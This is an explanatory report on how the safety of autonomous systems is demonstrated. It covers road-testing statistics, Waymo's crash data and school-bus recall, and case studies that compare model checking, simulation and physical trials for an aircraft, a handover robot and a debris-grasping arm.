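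A fleet that large will probably have some fatal crashes, even if it is safer than human drivers. According to *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), the RAND method then requires 4.97 billion miles to show that a car is safer than human drivers if its true fatality rate is 20% lower than theirs. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the car about 43. The difference of 11 is just large enough to rule out chance at 95% confidence.

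The 3/p rule also requires independent trials, and a car that drives the same quiet street 1,000 times has not had 1,000 independent trials of city driving. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the statistics to trials that may be correlated and finds that consecutive failures require more additional testing than scattered ones.

### Targets beyond the reach of testing

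For aircraft functions whose failure would be catastrophic, the usual target is one failure per billion hours. In 1993, Butler and Finelli showed that no practical amount of testing could demonstrate such a rate for software. They also considered a popular workaround, in which separate teams each write a version of the program and the system follows the majority.

Three versions might each fail once in 100,000 hours, a rate that 300,000 hours of testing per version can establish. If their failures are independent, two versions will fail together about three times in 10 billion hours, which meets the target. But if just 1% of one version's failures coincide with another's, the majority will fail at least once in 10 million hours, 100 times too often. Butler and Finelli pointed out that demonstrating independence accurately enough takes as much testing as demonstrating the target directly.

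Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by asking what a long record without failure says about the future. Suppose an assessor starts with no idea of the failure rate λ and treats all values as equally likely. After t hours without a failure, the probability density of λ is t·e^(−λt). The chance of surviving another t hours is

∫ t·e^(−λt) · e^(−λt) dλ = 1/2

with the integral running over all positive values of λ. A system that has worked for 1,000 hours therefore has only an even chance of working for the next 1,000. They also considered evidence from good development practice, earlier products and formal proof, and judged that none of it could justify a claim as strong as one failure per billion hours. A proof may rest on a wrong specification, for example, and nobody can show that the chance of this is as small as one in a billion.

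### Starting from earlier evidence

For less extreme targets, earlier evidence can considerably reduce the testing needed. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states how confident they were before the road test that the failure rate was below some low value. The method then uses the most pessimistic assumption about everything the assessor did not specify.

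Suppose proofs, simulations and track tests have made an assessor 90% confident that a car's fatality rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate. The most pessimistic assumption about the remaining 10% is that the car's rate is just above the human one, where it is hardest to detect. Every mile without a death makes this higher rate less likely relative to the lower one. The assessor's confidence reaches 95% after about 69 million such miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* gives both figures.

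The saving depends heavily on the starting confidence. In this example, an assessor who began at 50% would need 273 million miles, one who began at 80% would need 144 million, and one who began at 95% would need none. The assessor therefore has to justify that starting confidence before the road test, and no standard method converts a proof about the decision-maker into a percentage confidence.

A single death would also greatly weaken the claim. A death is 100 times as likely under the pessimistic possibility as under the optimistic one, so the car would need another 427 million miles without a death to make up for it. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* found that with 43 deaths, its conservative method needed 10 to 20 times as many miles as the other methods it compared.

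### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has by now driven about as far as Kalra and Paddock required. By June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, whoever was at fault:

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
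|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% less common, and those that injured cyclists were 86% less common. The published figures imply about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with 58 expected from the benchmark. Even allowing for chance in such a small number, the reduction is at least 85%.

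Waymo produces the comparison itself, using methods that Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues published in a peer-reviewed journal. The crash counts come from reports that Waymo must file with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and outsiders can download the data. The results have changed little as the mileage has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that an earlier comparison by Kusano and colleagues found 80% fewer injury crashes after only 7.1 million miles.

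The human benchmark uses police records for passenger vehicles on the same types of road, weighted towards the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Because many people do not report minor injuries, the researchers assume that police records miss 32% of injury crashes. Without that correction, the benchmark falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 and the reduction from 82% to about 74%, so the correction accounts for only part of the reduction.

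Other limits are harder to quantify. The human drivers in the comparison include drunk and distracted ones, so attentive, sober drivers would set a higher standard. The data exclude motorways and contain almost no snow, and the benchmark does not adjust for the time of day. Analysts also object that the cars travel only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Remote staff advise the cars in unusual situations, so the record reflects the whole service, not just the software.

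Waymo does not report deaths separately because it considers the mileage too small for a statistical comparison. At the 2013 national rate, one would expect about three deaths in 271.3 million miles, and the rate on city streets differs from the national average. The evidence about injuries is therefore strong for the streets where Waymo operates, but the evidence about deaths is much weaker.

### The school-bus recall

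Crash statistics can also miss a fault that has not yet hurt anyone. US drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. Starting in autumn 2025, Waymo cars stopped for such buses but then drove past them.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's own account, traces this to a conflict between two aims. The software had long included features to keep the car from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 left those features unchanged but altered the predictions they received about other road users' intentions. After the change, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car moved off to clear the road.

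The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known case occurred on 22 September. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October. Between 5 and 17 November, the company installed new software that no longer gave clearing the way priority over waiting for a school bus. In December, it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the update. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company believed its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers.

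The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations by early December. According to The Robot Report, five of them came after Waymo had assured the district that updates would solve the problem. In January, Education Week (2026) put the count at 23.

One of these later cases had a different cause. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus, then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" As NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) recounts, the assistant, in Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the bus while it was stopped. Checking the decision-making software alone would find nothing wrong if its specification allowed the car to trust the assistant. The failure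 arose in the exchange between the software and a person, so no test without remote staff could have exposed it.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the update was adequate. The regulator said that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the update (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

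The update did not end the violations, but it may have made them rarer. The faulty release was in general use for only about nine weeks, while the period after the update covers far more school days and miles. A fair comparison needs the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus before and after the update, which neither side has published. Human drivers commit these violations too, and School Bus Fleet reports that they were responsible for the vast majority of the thousands in Austin in one school year.

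A second decision error became known in spring 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes Waymo cars that detected a flooded lane on a higher-speed road and slowed down but did not stop. Waymo had no permanent fix when it filed the recall, so it narrowed the cars' operating domain with new weather restrictions and updated maps.

### Mileage belongs to a software version

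A record of safe driving is evidence about the version of the software that did the driving, and an updated system has no record of its own. Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025, and the following month the company released the software that caused the school-bus violations. By Waymo's account, the behaviour appeared only with that release, so the earlier miles could not have revealed it.

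The effect on the statistics depends on how rare the outcome is. NHTSA estimated in October 2025 that the fleet drove about two million miles a week, so the August release drove roughly 18 million miles in general use. Over that distance, there would be 68 crashes with an injury at the benchmark rate and about 12 at Waymo's average rate. A difference that large is easy to detect within one version. But at the national fatality rate there would be only 0.2 deaths, so having none is almost no evidence of safety. At two million miles a week, a single version would need more than two and a half years to reach 275 million miles.

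Waymo pools the miles from all its versions and says that dividing them up would leave too little data for each. The pooled figure measures how the service as a whole has affected road injuries, though it is weaker evidence that next week's release is safe. Successive versions share most of their code, so the old miles are still relevant, but how relevant depends on how likely an update is to make the car less safe. If one update in 100 makes the car more dangerous than a human driver, nobody can be more than 99% confident that an untested version is at least as safe as a human, however many miles earlier versions drove.

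Developers also need evidence about the update itself. Before release, they can compare the new version with the old one using proofs, repeated simulations and track tests. A gradual rollout limits the damage from faults these checks miss. If a company first installs an update in 5% of a fleet that drives two million miles a week, those cars cover 100,000 miles in the first week. A fault that causes a violation every 10,000 miles would probably show up about ten times, but one that causes a death every 50 million miles would almost certainly go undetected.

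## What proof, simulation and physical trials found on the same systems

One method may easily find a fault that another misses. The best evidence comes from studies that applied several methods to the same system and compared the results. Three of these studies cover a simulated aircraft, a robot that hands objects to people, and a robot arm for grasping space debris.

### An old fuel reading in VEC123

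In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, Webster, Cameron and colleagues used VEC123, a pilotless aircraft that exists only in simulation, to work out what evidence a manufacturer could offer a regulator. Its decision-maker, the Executive, is a belief–desire–intention program. It takes the aircraft through phases such as taxiing, cruising and landing, and repeatedly queries seven other programs for information such as fuel, position, nearby traffic and clearances.

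The team wrote 23 properties for AJPF, the model checker that runs the program itself on every input its environment model allows. Some came from the British Rules of the Air. Others came from interviews with experts about airmanship, the good practice expected of a pilot but not stated in any rule, such as checking the fuel before taxiing. One property required the Executive to stop trying to complete a mission once it was complete, which was too obvious to state to a human pilot.

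Most of the properties held at the first attempt. One that failed was

□ (B fuel ⇒ ◊ ¬B fuel)

where "fuel" stands for one particular reading of the fuel level. The property requires the Executive to delete each reading eventually. The Executive took a reading at three points in the mission but deleted it at only two of them, so the reading from before the first taxi stayed in its memory. After the next reading it held two fuel levels, and it could have approved a route that only the older, higher one would support.

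AJPF reported the violation in less than six minutes. The team had missed the fault in earlier flight simulations because the aircraft always carried enough fuel for the trip, so either reading would have led to the same decision. AJPF could detect the fault without a fuel shortage because the property concerned what the program remembered, not what happened as a result. After the programmers added the missing deletion, AJPF examined 365 states in about two hours and found no violation.

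A falsification search that varied the fuel load might also have exposed the fault, but only if it reached a case where the two readings led to different decisions. AJPF found the fault only because someone had thought to require the deletion.

### How flight simulation corrected the checker

One of the Rules of the Air forbids flying within 500 feet of any person, vessel, vehicle or structure, and the team applied this distance to other aircraft. The basic environment model represents whether the traffic sensor sends an alert, but not distances. AJPF could therefore prove that the Executive responds to an alert by starting an avoidance manoeuvre, but not that the manoeuvre keeps the aircraft at least 500 feet from other aircraft.

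The team therefore built a second environment model with positions, headings and speeds. An intruder approaches head-on at the same altitude, the sensor detects it at 20,000 feet, and the aircraft turns right and later turns back. They then ran the same encounter in the flight simulator:

| Source | Smallest separation |
|---|---|
| AJPF's environment model, instant turns | 1,129 feet |
| AJPF's environment model, gradual turns | 929 feet |
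| Flight simulator | 820 feet |

The first version of the model let the aircraft change its heading by 10.6 degrees instantly. In the simulator, the aircraft turned at 0.83 degrees per second, so the same turn took about 13 seconds. Adding this turn rate to the model removed 200 feet of the 309-foot difference between the model and the simulator. Webster and colleagues suggest that some of the remaining difference arises because the simulated aircraft also takes time to roll into a turn, which their model left out.

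With the corrected model, AJPF confirmed the 500-foot separation for every sensor range from about 16,700 to 20,000 feet, in steps of one metre. The correction didn't change the result, but both versions of the model overstated the separation. If the rule had required 900 feet, verification with even the corrected model would have passed an aircraft that came within 820 feet in the simulator. The team compared the model with the simulator only at the longest sensor range, which gives the aircraft the most warning, and didn't check the simulator against flights by a real aircraft.

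### Why a more detailed model can cover fewer cases

In the basic model, the alert can be on or off at each moment. Over ten moments, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sequences, and AJPF checks them all. These include sequences in which a sensor drops out halfway through the manoeuvre, or a second alert arrives just after the first has ended.

In the detailed model, the intruder's path determines the alert, so each encounter produces one sequence: off, on while the intruder is in range, then off again. If the intruder never came within range, AJPF would never reach the part of the program that avoids it. Varying the sensor range gave about 1,000 encounters, but all followed this pattern. The team had also reduced the Executive to the plans it needs for avoiding traffic, so the result about distance doesn't cover the full program.

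Engineers can recover some of the lost cases by also varying the intruder's starting point, speed and heading, but this adds many more states. Webster and colleagues also recommend using several models with different amounts of detail. That helps, but the models still leave some questions unanswered. Only the basic model covers a sensor that drops out, and only the detailed one includes distances, so neither shows that the aircraft stays 500 feet away when the sensor drops out.

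### Three success rates for BERT 2

BERT 2 is an upper-body humanoid robot that helps a person assemble a table. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) examines its handover of a table leg. The robot picks up the leg, holds it out and says that it is ready. It then checks whether the person is looking at the leg, has a hand on it and is pulling gently. It should let go only if all three are true.

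The team aimed for 95% of handovers to succeed in a factory and 60% in a research laboratory. They first modelled the robot and the person in PRISM, the probabilistic model checker, and assumed that each sensor is right 95% of the time. PRISM calculated a success rate of almost 100%, because the modelled robot could keep reading its three sensors for up to 100 seconds and all three would be right at once about 86% of the time (0.95³).

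The simulator ran the robot's real control code with a simulated body and person. Only 80 of 100 handovers succeeded, because the robot often dropped the leg, a fault missing from the PRISM model. The team then had the real robot pick up and carry the leg 100 times. It dropped the leg three times, so the fault was real but much rarer than in the simulator.

In the user trials, ten volunteers each practised until they had succeeded three times in a row, then made ten attempts. They completed 88 of the 100 handovers. The robot dropped the leg twice, failed to sense the person's pull seven times, and lost track of where the leg was three times.

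The team used these results to correct the simulator. They replaced default values for materials and the robot's joints with realistic ones, and made the simulated tracking system lose the leg in 3.1% of readings. Some volunteers had pulled more gently than the simulated person ever did, so the team lowered the minimum pull from 5 newtons to 1, a value they found by trial and error. In 500 new simulations, 439 handovers (87.8%) succeeded.

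The PRISM model needed several changes:

| Change to the PRISM model | Calculated success rate |
|---|---|
| None (assumed sensor errors of 5%) | almost 100% |
| Sensor error rates from the user trials | almost 100% |
| One reading from each sensor per handover | 90.0% |
| Robot drops the leg in 2% of handovers | 88.2% |
| Control software crashes in 0.2% of handovers | 88.0% |

The measured error rates did not change the model's result at first because the model applied them to each reading. The pressure sensor's 7.1% rate was for whole handovers, as it had missed the pull in 7 of 98. Limiting the model to one reading per handover corrected this and lowered the result by ten percentage points.

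The last change came from the simulator. In one of the 500 runs, the control software could not connect to the program that plans the arm's movements, and it crashed because nobody had written code to handle that failure. If this happens once in 500 handovers, there is about an 82% chance that it won't occur in 100 trials. The crash may never happen on the real robot, whose computer doesn't have to run a simulator as well, but the team cautiously assumed it would.

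All three methods now gave a success rate of about 88%, which meets the laboratory's target but not the factory's.

### How much the agreement is worth

The final PRISM result is the product of four measured rates:

0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998 ≈ 0.880

The factors are the chances that the robot senses the pull, keeps track of the leg, holds on to it and does not crash. The first three come from the user trials, so the result had to be close to the 88% from those trials. Webster and colleagues also tuned the simulator to match the same trials, and they acknowledge that this makes it look slightly more accurate than it is. The three figures are therefore not independent checks on one another. A stronger test would be to predict the success rate for a new object or new volunteers before running the trials.

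Webster and colleagues report the average of the three results as 87.9% ± 0.1%. That margin describes only how closely the three results agree. The success rate is much less certain, since 88 successes in 100 trials would be compatible with any true rate from about 80% to 94%, even if all the trials were independent. The trials also involved a narrow group of ten volunteers, eight of whom worked in robotics or studied it, and all of whom were trying to make the handover succeed.

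The comparison was still useful because it exposed faults in the robot and in both models, and designers can use the corrected PRISM model to evaluate design changes. A perfect pressure sensor, for instance, would raise the product to only 94.8%, so meeting the factory's target would require another improvement as well.

### One requirement checked in different ways

The robot also had to hand over the leg whenever the person was ready. It did so in all 446 simulations that tested this, but in only 88 of 98 user trials. In the simulator, an automatic check counted the person as ready when the robot's sensors indicated it. In the trials, people judged readiness from what they saw and from video. The simulations therefore tested whether the robot responded correctly to its sensor readings, while the trials also tested whether those readings were accurate.

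The opposite requirement, that the robot must not let go if the person is not ready, matters more for safety. PRISM calculated that the robot always meets it, and the robot kept hold of the leg in all 53 simulations where the sensors reported that the person was not ready. The user trials never tested this requirement because every volunteer was ready every time. They therefore could not show how often the sensors report that a person is ready when the person is looking away, and the team set that rate to zero in the PRISM model. All the evidence for this requirement assumes that the sensors never make this error.

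### Hardware limits in a debris-grasping system

The space-debris study kept its checks consistent in a better way, by using the same run-time monitors on records from the simulator and from a physical testbed with two robot arms. In *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal*, Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues (2022) examined a system that uses a camera to choose a gripping point on the nozzle of a spent rocket motor, then grips the nozzle and pulls the motor closer. They wrote the requirements in restricted English, which NASA's FRET tool translates into temporal logic, and derived the monitors from eight of the 20 requirements.

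They also translated the software that chooses the gripping point from Python into Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and proved that it selects the best-scoring grasp from its list of candidates. They could not prove that filtering the camera's data always leaves some points, so they changed the Dafny version to return the unfiltered data if nothing would be left. The proof applies to the Python program only if that program does the same.

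The simulated system met its requirements, but the physical one at first failed two of them. The arm had to pull the motor 0.3 to 0.5 metres, but its built-in safety mode stopped it sooner. The gripper had to apply 180 newtons, which was its maximum, and it did not always reach that. The simulator included neither limit, and the Dafny proof did not cover force or pulling distance.

The team responded by relaxing the requirements, reducing the minimum pull by a third and accepting any grip between 100 and 180 newtons, a range they found by experiment. This is reasonable if a weaker grip still holds the motor. In a separate test, they set the grip to 40 newtons, the motor slipped out, and the monitors reported the fault. But hardware will pass a requirement that engineers adjusted to fit it, so the new limits need a justification based on the mission, such as the mass of the debris and how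 hard the arm has to pull.

None of the methods covered the requirement that the debris be motionless before the gripper touches it. The team never set the debris moving in the simulator or on the testbed. Farrell and colleagues note that a system in orbit would need a way to tell whether its target is moving.

### Which method found which fault

| System | Fault or gap | Found by | Why another method missed it |
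|---|---|---|---|
| VEC123 | Executive kept an old fuel reading | Model checking | Simulated flights always had enough fuel |
| VEC123 | Environment model overstated separation by 309 feet | Flight simulation | The model's aircraft turned instantly |
| BERT 2 | Robot could drop the table leg | Simulation | The PRISM model did not allow for it |
| BERT 2 | Simulator greatly exaggerated how often this happens | Tests of the real robot | The simulator used default physical values |
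| BERT 2 | Sensors missed gentle pulls | User trials | The simulated person always pulled harder |
| BERT 2 | Control software crashed | Simulation | Too rare to expect in 100 trials |
| BERT 2 | Robot moved too fast when resetting | Simulation and user trials | The PRISM model had no speeds |
| Debris grasping | Arm and gripper could not meet two requirements | Monitors on the physical testbed | The simulator left out the hardware's limits |

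Several of these faults were in the models rather than the robots, and an engineer who had used only one method would have relied on the faulty model. The table can't show which method is best in general, since the researchers chose how much effort to put into each one. It also leaves out any fault that all the methods missed.

### Joining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case combines such results in an argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its main claim is divided into smaller claims, and those are divided again, until evidence can support each one directly. The safety case also includes the conditions under which the argument applies. Many safety cases are drawn as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation, which has separate symbols for claims, reasoning, evidence and context.

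Suppose a factory wanted to claim that BERT 2 can safely hand table legs to trained workers. Part of its safety case might look like this:

- **The robot lets go only when the worker is ready.** The PRISM result and the 53 simulations support this claim, but only if the sensors never wrongly report that a worker is ready. The factory would need new trials in which people deliberately look away or take their hands off the leg.
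- **The robot's hand moves slower than 250 millimetres per second within 10 centimetres of the worker.** The robot met this requirement in all 90 trials that tested it. The speeds and distances came from the robot's own sensors, though, and Webster and colleagues say that real verification should use independent ones. The simulations add nothing here, because the simulated hand and person never came that close.
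- **The robot starts at a restricted speed.** This claim is false. The robot broke the limit in 20 of 98 trials and 63 of 500 simulations, so engineers would have to correct it before anyone could accept the safety case.

Setting out the argument in this way exposes a missing piece of evidence that an overall success rate of 88% would hide. How much it exposes depends on how the argument includes the results. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) reports that formal verification results are traditionally attached as references where the argument calls for evidence. A reference might record only that PRISM verified the requirement. Unless the argument also includes the model's assumptions, a reader would not learn that the model assumes sensors never mistakenly report a worker as ready.

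Some specialists therefore recommend writing a safety argument, which gives reasons why the robot is safe, and a separate confidence argument, which gives reasons to trust the evidence. For BERT 2, the number of successful handovers belongs in the safety argument, and an explanation of how the team tuned its models belongs in the confidence argument, so that readers know not to count the same trials three times.

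### How confidence from different methods adds up

There is no accepted way to calculate how much confidence such a collection of evidence justifies. In their 2026 workshop report, Farrell and colleagues call it an open question how to combine the outputs of different methods. They ask whether a proof and a test deserve different levels of confidence, whether the total confidence can be quantified, and how to be sure that two methods check the same property. The two meanings of "ready" in the BERT 2 study show that this last concern is justified.

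The main mathematical difficulty is that methods can share mistakes. Suppose a proof and a set of simulations each have a 10% chance of missing a serious fault. If their misses are independent, the chance that both miss it is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. Now suppose that half of each method's misses have a common cause, such as a requirement that both teams misread. Both methods then miss the fault 5% of the time from that cause alone, and about 5.3% of the time in total. Adding the second method roughly halves the risk, whereas an independent method would cut it to a tenth. Engineers rarely know how many failures have a common cause, which is also a problem for systems in which several versions of a program vote.

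Having different people build the formal model and the simulator can reduce the errors the two share. Webster and colleagues cite a team that did this for a robot's navigation software, and warn that using one model for both formal checking and simulation exposes both results to the same modelling errors. Building separate models takes more work, and both teams may still start from the same mistaken requirement.

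When methods continue to give different results, Webster and colleagues suggest relying on the lowest figure. If three methods give a system's reliability as 92%, 93% and 98%, all three results support a claim of at least 92%. This is a sensible precaution, but the true reliability could still be lower. If the 92% came from 46 successes in 50 tests, the true figure could be as low as about 81%, and an optimistic assumption common to all three methods would make every figure too high.

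An assessor's starting confidence before a road test is still largely a judgement. In their workshop report, Farrell and colleagues hope for standard templates for evidence within ten years and reusable patterns for whole safety cases in 10 to 20. Until then, engineers can list the assumptions that all their methods share and test those first. For BERT 2, that means trials with people who are not ready to take the leg, and for the debris system, trials with a moving target.
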